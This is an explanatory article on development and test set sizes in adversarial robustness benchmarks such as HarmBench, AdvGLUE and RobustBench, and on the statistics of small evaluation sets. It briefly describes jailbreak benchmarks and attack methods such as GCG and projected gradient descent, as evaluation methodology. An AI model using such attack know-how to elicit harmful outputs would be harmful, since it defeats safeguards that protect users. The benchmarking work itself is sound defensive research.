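# Development and test set sizes in adversarial robustness benchmarks

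## What are the development and test sets of a robustness benchmark, and how large are they?

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how often a machine learning model behaves correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. These inputs may be photographs with slightly altered pixels, sentences with a carefully placed misspelling, or requests phrased to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The benchmark's creators usually publish one part of the examples, the development set, so that others can test and adjust their methods on it, and reserve another part, the test set, for the final score. The development set is often much smaller. A large image competition in 2017 had 1,000 development images and 5,000 test images, and a chatbot benchmark in 2024 had 100 harmful behaviours for development and 410 for testing. A team may therefore choose which method to submit or publish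 based on a few hundred examples.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary has modified to cause a misclassification. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. A classifier may still label the modified input correctly, so it makes sense to speak of a model's accuracy on a set of adversarial examples. Language researchers use the term more loosely and include sentences that people wrote from scratch to cause a model to make mistakes.

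A threat model specifies what the attacker may do and what the attacker knows. For image classifiers, a set of allowed changes to the image defines what the attacker may do. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers and writes this set as Δ. One of its leaderboards uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range.

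Attackers' knowledge of the model varies just as much, and a robustness figure means little without knowing what the attacker knew. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights. In the competition that Kurakin and colleagues ran at NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference, attackers could not send the target model any trial images and had to fool classifiers they had never seen. For the follow-up contest a year later, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, planned to allow up to 1,000 queries per image, because they considered it much easier to defend against generic attacks than against attacks fitted to one model.

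Chatbots have no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes a list of harmful behaviours, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes, and lets the attack method use any prompt to elicit each one. A prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse is commonly called a jailbreak.

### What the scores measure

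Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of examples on which a model gives the right answer under every allowed change. For a classifier f and labelled examples (x, y), it is the share of examples for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ.

There are far too many allowed changes to check every one, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays practical as the network grows. Researchers run an attack instead. A typical one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the model's error and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed set.

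If the search finds a change that flips the answer, the model has failed on that example. If the search finds nothing, the evaluator counts the example as robust, although a better search might have succeeded. Suppose a model withstands every allowed change on 40 of 100 images. A weak attack might break 30 images and give a robust accuracy of 70%, and a stronger one might break 50 and give 50%, but no attack can push the figure below 40%. Robust accuracy measured with a given attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy on the images tested. It isn't necessarily an upper bound for images in general, because another 100 images could be easier or harder.

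How tight the bound is depends on the attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool, so adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. Croce and colleagues say that AutoAttack gives more accurate figures than the original publications for almost all models. They also record any lower figure that an outside attack achieves. The top CIFAR-10 entry in their paper scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% after a further attack. This gap of 0.02 percentage points is reassuring for that model, but it doesn't prove that the bound is tight, because both searches can miss the same weakness. Certified methods instead give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can flip certain answers. These lower bounds are often far below the true value, and RobustBench leaves them out.

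Attack success rate measures robustness from the attacker's side, but benchmarks define it with different denominators. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of language understanding known as AdvGLUE, divides by the number of examples the model got right before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 sentences correctly and an attack flips 60 of those 80, the attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%, while robust accuracy is 20%. HarmBench uses the percentage of attack prompts that elicit the behaviour. It doesn't first exclude cases where the model complies with the plain, undisguised request, so these count as successes for the attacker. Success rates from the two benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable.

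AdvGLUE's headline score is accuracy on a fixed collection of adversarial examples, with no attack run against the model being tested. Much of the collection consists of sentences that had already fooled three other language models, so a model's score can fall below its robust accuracy on ordinary sentences. The upper-bound argument therefore does not apply to AdvGLUE.

### Training, development and test sets

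During training, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to fit the training examples. Developers use the development set, or validation set, to compare configurations, such as different checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), hyperparameter settings, prompts or refusal thresholds, and keep the one that scores best. They use the test set only to estimate how well the chosen configuration performs, and this estimate is unbiased only if nobody used the test set to make the choice.

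Many robustness benchmarks supply only development and test examples, leaving participants to train on ordinary data. AdvGLUE uses the training sets of GLUE, an established suite of language tasks, which range from 2,490 to 392,702 examples per task. For the 2018 vision contest, Brendel and colleagues expected participants to train on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images, and provided 500 images for development. Attackers also have settings to tune, and attack teams in the 2017 competition received the same development images as the defenders. HarmBench prohibits tuning either attacks or defences on its test behaviours.

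Benchmark designers intend different uses for the development set. Kurakin and colleagues released theirs so that teams could develop their solutions on it. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the test behaviours, or on behaviours semantically identical to them, which leaves the validation behaviours for tuning. Wang and colleagues intend theirs only to help participants understand the tasks and the data format. A few items per task are enough for that purpose. They may be far too few for choosing between two similar models, though a team that downloads the set can still use it that way.

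### Sizes in practice

For the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave participants 1,000 of these images at the start as the DEV set and kept another 5,000 secret as the FINAL set. The competition opened in early July 2017, with three optional development rounds on August 1, September 1 and September 15 and a final deadline of October 1. In each round, the organisers ran all attacks on the images, ran all defences on the resulting images and computed scores. They used the DEV set in the development rounds and the FINAL set only in the last round.

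Teams thus got feedback on the same 1,000 images from both their own experiments and official scores against their rivals' programs. The organisers report that the best submissions' lead over the baselines grew with every round. Part of this improvement was measured on images the participants had on their own machines, so it may reflect a closer fit to those images as well as better methods.

The 2018 plan by Brendel and colleagues divided the images differently, with 500 for development and 4,500 for testing. The test images were split into eight sets of 500 for intermediate evaluations and one untouched set of 500 for the final ranking, although the proposal's protocol section gives 200 secret images, not 500, for each intermediate round. According to the same section, the organisers would find the leading entries by testing every pairing of model and attack on 10 images, dropping the worse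 half of the submissions, testing the rest on 20, and continuing until ten models and ten attacks remained, so a submission could have lost its chance at the top five after only ten images. The organisers may have run the contest differently from this plan.

HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues put 100 in the validation set and 410 in the test set. The benchmark is public, so the separation depends on researchers not tuning their methods on the test set. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues specify public image datasets, perturbation limits and a standard attack, but mention no development set. Researchers who want a place on the leaderboard have to find their own examples for tuning.

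AILuminate, a much larger benchmark, comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry-standard tests. It covers 12 categories of hazard, and its first version has 24,000 human-written prompts (MLCommons, 2026). For each language, MLCommons lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. The main benchmark measures safety under ordinary use, which is easier to achieve than robustness. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, but every model tested was less safe when the prompts were adversarial.

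| Benchmark | Development set | Test set | What one item is | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 competition | 1,000 | 5,000, secret | an unaltered photograph | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge (2018), as planned | 500 | 4,500, secret: eight intermediate sets of 500 and a final 500 | an unaltered photograph | Brendel and colleagues |
| AdvGLUE (2021) | about 10% | about 90%: 4,978, hidden | a finished adversarial example | Wang and colleagues |
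| HarmBench (2024) | 100 | 410, public | a harmful behaviour to elicit | Mazeika and colleagues |
| AILuminate Safety v1.0 (sizes as of 2026) | 12,000 per language | 12,000 per language, private | a hazardous prompt | MLCommons |

The rows count different kinds of items. In the image contests, the organisers stored ordinary photographs, and the attacks later produced adversarial versions of them. The final round of 2017 had 91 non-targeted attacks, which aim at any wrong label, and 65 targeted ones, which aim at a particular label. Together they could produce 780,000 altered images from 5,000 photographs. These would still show only 5,000 distinct scenes, and an unusually easy photograph would be easy in many of its versions.

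### The construction and split of AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from five GLUE tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), recognising duplicate questions (QQP), and three tasks about whether one text follows from or answers another (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). They took the source examples from GLUE's development sets, sampling 1,000 cases from each of the larger sets and using the smaller ones whole.

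Wang and colleagues then ran automatic attacks on these sentences. Some attacks change words, for instance by turning "foolish" into "fo01ish" or by substituting a synonym. Others paraphrase the sentence or rearrange its syntax. The attacks targeted BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and the researchers kept an altered sentence made against one of these only if it also fooled the other two. They discarded word-level alterations that changed more than 15% of the words, and from each sentence-level attack they kept the examples closest in meaning to the originals.

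Crowd workers judged the remaining examples. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly. Five workers labelled each adversarial example, which was kept if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original. Wang and colleagues also added examples that did not need this filter: sentences with distracting material such as random web links, and items from four existing collections of human-written or template-based tests. One of these collections was ANLI, whose annotators, in each of several rounds, wrote sentences to fool the current model. The researchers sampled from the additions so that each attack contributed a similar number of examples.

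The researchers then split the unaltered source sentences at random in a ratio of 9:1. All adversarial examples made from the larger share went into the hidden test set, and those made from the smaller share became the public development set. Splitting by source sentence keeps all versions of a sentence in the same set. For example, three versions of a film review might remain, one with a typo, one with a synonym and one paraphrased, all with the same correct label. If the researchers had split the finished examples at random instead, the typo version might have landed in the development set and the paraphrase in the test set, and a team could have learned the test answer from the public version.

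The human-written items are not based on GLUE sentences, so Wang and colleagues split them at random, with 90% for test and 10% for development. Some of these items come from CheckList, a method that fills templates to produce many similar cases. A random split can therefore put one item in the development set and another made from the same template in the test set.

The ratio of 9:1 also applies to source sentences, not to finished examples. One sentence may give rise to several valid adversarial versions and another to none, with the result that the development set need not hold exactly a tenth of the total. The hidden part is very uneven:

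- By task, it has 1,864 examples for MNLI, 1,420 for SST-2, 968 for QNLI, 422 for QQP and 304 for RTE.
- By type of attack, it runs from 1,013 examples with distracting additions down to 57 from AdvSQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions with misleading sentences attached.

If 57 AdvSQuAD items are 90% of the total, the public development set has only about six examples for testing how a model handles that type of attack.

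To get a test score, participants upload their model to the CodaLab platform, which runs it on the hidden examples and returns a diagnostic report. The original sentences come from GLUE's development sets, which anyone can download, so it is mainly the alterations that are secret.

### Why designers keep the development set small

Valid adversarial examples take a lot of work to produce. Wang and colleagues' filters removed, on average, between about 86% (SST-2) and 96% (QQP) of successful attacks. In their abstract, they attribute the loss of around 90% to attacks that changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the body of the paper shows that automatic checks for transfer between models and for the number of changed words removed 60–80% of the candidates. Of the remainder, 30–40% were removed because annotators disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. With five judgments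 per candidate, each surviving example required roughly a dozen human judgments, on top of the computing. If the number of valid examples is fixed, each one a designer puts in the development set leaves one fewer for the test set.

A larger test set gives the final score a narrower confidence interval, which matters because other researchers will quote that score. Moving 500 examples from the test set to the development set helps participants make slightly better-informed choices during development, but it makes the final score slightly less certain.

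A published example also cannot be made secret again. MLCommons explains that developers can train directly on open test data, and that even companies with policies against this struggle to keep it out of their enormous training sets. The resulting scores reflect memorisation. MLCommons reports that 26 AI benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 under BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality, while MLCommons's own AILuminate scored 75. Scale AI's *Fortress* has over 1,010 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, of which 500 are public and others are private to guard against contamination. Its leaderboard combines public and private prompts, so the public ones still count towards the ranking.

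Attacks also take time to run, which favours a small set even when examples are plentiful. Under the 2018 rules, an attack could spend up to 900 seconds on a batch of ten images. At that limit, scoring one attack on 200 images against the five leading models would take 25 hours if the batches ran one after another. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG, a strong attack on language models, takes 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a seven-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre processor. At that rate, producing one prompt for each of 100 behaviours takes about 33 hours. A team that compares ten versions of a defence needs ten such runs, and a development set four times the size would quadruple the time.

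Designers who can make more items can publish a large development set and still keep the test set secret, so the two sets need not be in a ratio of one to nine or one to four. For example, MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that suppliers for AILuminate wrote more than twice the number of prompts required, which MLCommons then split into a practice test and a hidden official test. The practice set is for in-house testing, and MLCommons also released a tenth of it as an open demonstration set. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users* page, nobody may publish practice results under the MLCommons name.

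AILuminate's practice set is large, since writing a hazardous prompt takes much less work than finding an alteration that fools three models and still satisfies four out of five annotators. MLCommons also has a draft jailbreak benchmark, which is smaller. According to MLCommons, its text version starts from a subset of 1,200 seed prompts and passes each one to an attack generator.

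## How far can a score from a small set be from the true value?

A team that tests a model on 100 examples usually wants to know how the model would do on all the examples that could have been in the set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats an evaluation's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen pool. The true value is the model's average score over the whole pool, and sampling error is the gap between that average and the score on the examples drawn. A count of how many of HarmBench's 100 validation behaviours an attack elicits has sampling error only when it is used to estimate how the attack would do on other behaviours.

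### The standard error of a proportion

Score each example 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the true accuracy. A randomly drawn example scores 1 with probability p, so its mean score is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n examples has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the accuracy and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy:

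SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For large n, the central limit theorem implies that measured accuracies from repeated samples form a bell curve around the true accuracy p, with about 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of p. The measured accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is therefore an approximate 95% confidence interval, a range that contains p in about 95% of repeated samples. Since p is unknown, people use the measured accuracy in its place to calculate the standard error.

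| Number of examples | Half-width at 50% accuracy | Half-width at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| 410 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

An attack that succeeds on half of HarmBench's 100 validation behaviours could thus have a true success rate between about 40% and 60%. If it succeeded on half of the 410 test behaviours, the range would be about 45% to 55%. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so a set with a tenth of the examples gives an interval √10 (about 3.2) times as wide, and halving an interval takes four times as many examples.

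Published tables often contain gaps far smaller than this. On the 1,420 hidden examples of AdvGLUE's sentiment task, SST-2, Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 58.59% for the language model ELECTRA and 58.52% for RoBERTa, a difference of one correct answer (832 against 831).

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Robustness scores are often close to 0% or 100%. If a defence blocks all 100 harmful requests in a set, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/100) = 0 and an interval of no width, even though 100 requests can't prove the defence perfect. The interval can also extend below 0% or above 100%. Wang and colleagues tested a version of BERT, trained with a robust method called SMART, on 57 misleading questions from AdvSQuAD. It got one right (1.75%), so the simple interval runs from −1.7% to 5.2%.

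The simple 95% interval also contains the true value less than 95% of the time. If a defence fails on 1% of requests, a sample of 100 will contain no failures 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). The interval will then have zero width and miss the true rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

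Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Wilson's method keeps every true rate p for which the observed score p̂ is within z = 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out at p, not at p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The extra terms in the Wilson interval pull its centre towards 50% and keep its width above zero. For one correct answer out of 57, the interval is 0.3% to 9.3%.

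The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. For k failures in n trials, its upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. With no failures, the lower limit is zero.

| Failures in 100 | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
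| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 39.8% to 60.2% |

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 100 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% at a failure rate of 1%, 13% at 2% and 4.8% at 3%. A run of 100 trials without a failure is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is the one-sided 95% limit. The table's limit of 3.6% is slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. The one-sided limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so a run without failures on HarmBench's 410 test behaviours would lower it to about 0.7%. A system that fails on 3% of attacks could still be dangerous if attackers can try thousands of times.

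Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is usually wider than necessary. But Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, while Wilson achieves it only on average. If the true failure rate is 0.17%, the Wilson interval misses it whenever 100 trials include at least one failure, which happens about 16% of the time. A developer who wants to claim that failures are rare therefore has good reason to accept the wider interval.

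When an evaluation has a large number of questions, Miller recommends the simple interval and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the simple interval works for thousands of questions. But they argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large sets. Their argument is persuasive for a single score on independent examples, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code. With 50 failures in 100, however, the endpoints of the three methods' intervals differ by at most 0.6 points, so the choice matters mainly for very high and very low scores.

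### Comparing two methods on the same examples

Developers mostly use a development set to find out which of two methods is better. Their scores share a source of noise if both methods faced the same examples, because an unusually easy set raises both. A paired comparison removes much of this shared noise by using only the examples on which the methods differ. Suppose that two defences, A and B, face the same 100 attacks:

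| | B holds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 55 | 5 |
| A fails | 12 | 28 |

A scores 60% and B scores 67%. If the two scores came from separate samples, their variances would add up and the 95% interval for the seven-point difference would be about ±13 points. In the paired comparison, each attack contributes +1 if only B holds, −1 if only A holds and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of attacks on which the defences differ and D is the difference in accuracy, the variance of these values is d − D², and the standard error of the difference is

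√((d − D²)/n) = √((0.17 − 0.07²)/100) = 0.041.

The interval shrinks to about ±8 points. It still includes zero.

McNemar's test asks the same question with counts. If A and B were equally good, the 17 attacks on which they differ should split roughly evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. With b for the attacks that only B withstands and c for those that only A withstands, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c) = (12 − 5)²/17 = 2.9.

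A value above 3.84 would be significant at the usual 5% level. With so few differing examples, an exact calculation is safer. A fair coin tossed 17 times splits 12 to 5 or more unevenly about 14% of the time, so a seven-point lead on 100 examples is weak evidence that B is better.

Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no new data. The reduction is larger when the two models tend to fail on the same examples. If their per-example scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller gives a reduction of a third for this case, but the paper's own inputs give a half.) Readers can't do a paired analysis from two published percentages, so Miller asks developers to report the paired difference and its standard error as well. Bowyer and colleagues found that, on small sets, the paired version of the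 simple interval also contains the true difference less often than its stated rate. They recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for the correlation between the models.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. At the 5% significance level, a measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting D equal to 2.80 × √((d − D²)/n) and solving for n gives

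n = 7.84(d − D²)/D².

If two methods differ on a fifth of the examples (d = 0.2), detecting a true difference of 10 points takes about 150 examples, 5 points about 620, and 2 points about 3,900. The smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 12 points with 100 examples, 5.6 points with the 500 development images planned for the 2018 vision contest, and 3.9 points with the 1,000 from the 2017 competition.

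Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, reached similar numbers by simulation. They simulated many test sets for two models that agree on 90% of examples, one of which is truly two points better, and applied McNemar's test to each set. The power was about 25% with 500 examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. The formula gives 1,950 examples for this case. They note that 500 examples would be enough if the improvement were four points, or if the models agreed on 97.5% of examples. Two very similar models are easier to compare than their small difference in score suggests, because they disagree on fewer examples and the comparison therefore has less noise.

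Low power also distorts the differences that reach significance. In the case with 500 examples, the true difference is 2 points, but a measured difference has to be about 2.8 points to count as significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference. Card and colleagues estimate that the average exaggeration is a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.1 for 2,000 examples. A significant result on a small set can even make the worse model look better.

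Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, on which AdvGLUE is based. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and estimated the smallest difference that each test set could detect with 80% power:

| GLUE task | Test examples | Smallest detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
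| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

For SST-2, the typical claimed improvement was about half the smallest difference the test set could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues had to estimate how often the models agreed, which makes the figures for individual tasks approximate. They suggested no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

Miller uses a more general version of the formula to calculate that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses the variance from the miscalculated pairing example, and the correct variance would give about 730. Miller's advice is consistent with the finding that 1,821 examples are too few for SST-2, because the typical improvement on SST-2 was about half a point rather than three. Miller's assumptions are also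 favourable. Even the uncorrected variance corresponds to two models that differ on only about 11% of right-or-wrong questions, and models whose answers vary between attempts can differ on many more. In another of Miller's examples, with one random answer per question, the smallest difference that 198 questions can detect is about 13 points.

The formula requires a guess at d before the test. A developer can estimate d from the development set if both methods have already been run on it. Card and colleagues checked this with 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Differences in accuracy and rates of agreement on the development set each had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the test set. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the result doesn't show that a half-point lead on the development set will carry over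 to the test set. The check is also valid only if nobody has inflated the development scores, for example by choosing the best of several.

On the 1,420 SST-2 sentences in AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues report 61.69% accuracy for RoBERTa trained with FreeLB, a robust training method, and 60.56% for the language model T5, a gap of 16 sentences. If the two models differed on a fifth of the sentences, McNemar's statistic would be only 0.9, and a reliable comparison would need about 12,000 sentences.

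### Related examples

All the calculations so far treat examples as independent, but those in AdvGLUE are not, because several can come from one source sentence. A model that misclassifies a sarcastic review will probably misclassify it again when one word has a typo. AdvGLUE's SST-2 test set includes 204 examples with replaced synonyms, 197 with typos, 211 with altered syntax and 320 with distracting additions, among others. CheckList templates supplied 158 of the examples, and the other 1,262 derive from the original SST-2 development set. About 785 of that set's 872 sentences were available for the hidden part, so each available sentence contributed at least 1.6 examples on average.

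The design effect measures how much information this costs. Suppose that the examples come in clusters of m, and that the scores of any two in a cluster have correlation r. If each score has variance v, the total for one cluster has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv(1 + (m − 1)r).

If examples come in clusters of m, with correlation r between scores in the same cluster and none between clusters, the variance of the mean score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent scores. Dividing the number of examples by this factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise mean. It equals the number of examples when r = 0 and the number of clusters when r = 1.

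Wang and colleagues don't report r for AdvGLUE. If it were 0.5 and every source sentence had three versions, the design effect would be 2. The 1,420 examples would then be equivalent to 710 independent ones, and the interval at 50% accuracy would widen from ±2.6 to ±3.7 points. With an average of 1.6 versions per sentence and the same r, the design effect would be 1.3 if the versions were evenly distributed. They aren't, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, because large clusters raise the design effect more than small ones lower it.

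Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which estimates the effect of clustering from the data. For every pair of examples in the same cluster, it multiplies their differences from the average score. If the examples in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and increase the estimated variance. On results from Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one for DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages. For RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was only 1.10 times. DROP's score was therefore about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions.

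Miller and Bowyer disagree more seriously about clustered evaluations than about single scores. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered evaluations and found that intervals based on the clustered standard error were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster achieved the right coverage. This test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same model it used. In further simulations where the data did not match its assumptions, its coverage was generally at least as good as the simple interval's.

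Evidence from real model answers supports the concern about small numbers of clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school maths problems made from templates with interchangeable details. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points. The simple 95% interval stayed as wide as before, so it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which serves the same purpose as a clustered standard error, raised this to 85%, still below 95% because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary.

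Qiu therefore estimated the correlation from a separate set of problems and got 0.74, which for clusters of ten gives a design effect of 7.7 and an effective sample size of 13. Widening the intervals accordingly brought their coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated sets. The correlation can also be very low, so knowing that examples share a source is not enough to tell how much information is lost. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, tasks from the same repository had a median correlation of 0.034, and forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones.

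In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' scores, not between the scores themselves. If all versions of a sentence are equally hard for both models, that shared difficulty cancels out, but not if one model handles a certain kind of sentence better. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect to models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating each subject as a cluster made some neighbours harder to tell apart, chiefly those ranked fourth to seventh.

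It is debatable whether subjects should count as clusters. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, Qiu found that the design effect predicted the spread of scores well when each sample drew its problems from randomly selected subjects and difficulty levels. When Qiu fixed the mix, the simple interval worked without correction. If a benchmark has the same 14 subjects in every edition, the choice of subjects adds no random variation to the scores, unless users want to generalise to subjects that the benchmark doesn't cover. AdvGLUE's source sentences are more clearly clusters, because another edition would start from other sentences.

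### The error of a weak attack

A larger set brings the measured score closer to what the same attack would give on the whole pool of examples, but it doesn't reduce the gap between that score and the model's true worst-case accuracy. If a model's worst-case accuracy is 40% but it scores 70% under a weak attack, a test on 100 images will give about 70% ± 9 points, and a test on 10,000 will give about 70% ± 0.9 points. Both intervals are centered about 30 points too high.

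The gap can be very large if the attack is weak. When Wang and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks on SST-2 sentences, the average success rate against their three models ranged from 0.57% for AdvFever, which rewrites sentences according to fixed rules, to 97.69% for T3, which uses the model's internals to search for changes. Testing only with AdvFever would have made the models look almost perfectly robust, and using several hundred sentences would have made that result look precise. Many of T3's successes were invalid, for instance because the attack had changed the sentence's meaning, but after the researchers filtered the results, T3 still succeeded on 10.45% of sentences and AdvFever on 0.23%.

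A weak attack can also put two defences in the wrong order. Suppose that defence A truly withstands 40% of attacks and B withstands 50%, but A confuses the attack used in the test, so A scores 70% and B scores 60%. A's false ten-point lead might not be statistically significant on 100 examples, but it almost certainly would be on 5,000, using McNemar's test.

For language models, the judge that decides whether an answer is harmful can introduce a similar error. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that the judge's settings alone could change an attack's success rate on the same prompts. In a set of ten prompts, one changed verdict moves the score by ten percentage points. Adding prompts reduces the effect of each verdict, but it doesn't correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict.

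Whether sampling error or the error from an imperfect attack matters more depends on the benchmark. For the top CIFAR-10 model in the original RobustBench paper, a further attack lowered the score by 0.02 points, which is negligible compared with the sampling error of about 0.9 points either way on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

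## What does tuning on a small development set do to the result?

The configuration that scores highest on a development set is usually fairly good, but its score is usually also too high, because the examples happened to favour it. Suppose defence A truly withstands 50% of attacks and defence B withstands 53%, but on a development set of 100 examples A scores 56% and B scores 52%. A developer who chooses by these scores keeps A, which scored six points above its true rate and is three points worse than B.

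The six-point excess is selection optimism, the amount by which the winner's development score exceeds its true score because the developer picked the highest scorer. The three points lost by not choosing B are selection loss. Scoring the winner on a fresh test set corrects the optimism, but the winner is still three points worse than B.

Suppose the developer now runs A once on a test set that played no part in the choice. A has a 50% chance of withstanding each test attack, whatever made the developer prefer it, so its expected test score is 50%. This would be equally true if the developer had chosen A on ten examples or by tossing a coin. In symbols, if D is the development set, c(D) is the configuration it leads the developer to choose, and the test examples are independent of D, then

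E[test score of c(D) | D] = true score of c(D).

The precision of the test score depends only on the size of the test set. But the score is unbiased only for the chosen configuration, and it may understate what the same defence could achieve with better tuning. A published comparison of two defences therefore partly reflects which team was luckier with its development set. If the developer scores three configurations on the test set and reports the best, the test set is being used as a second development set, and the reported score is biased upward.

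### When all configurations are equally good

Selection optimism is easiest to calculate when all k configurations have the same true accuracy p and their scores have independent errors. Each score is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean p and standard error σ = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of development examples. The expected optimism is σ times the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution.

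To find this maximum, write Φ(x) for the probability that one draw falls below x and φ(x) for the height of the bell curve at x. The largest of k draws falls below x only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

mₖ = k ∫ x Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula for any rank and notes that a computer can evaluate the integral numerically. Chen and Tyler (1999) found a good approximation, the point below which a standard normal draw falls with probability 0.5264^(1/k). For k = 20 configurations, this gives 1.86, compared with the exact value of 1.87.

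At 50% accuracy, σ is 5 points for 100 examples and 1.58 points for 1,000.

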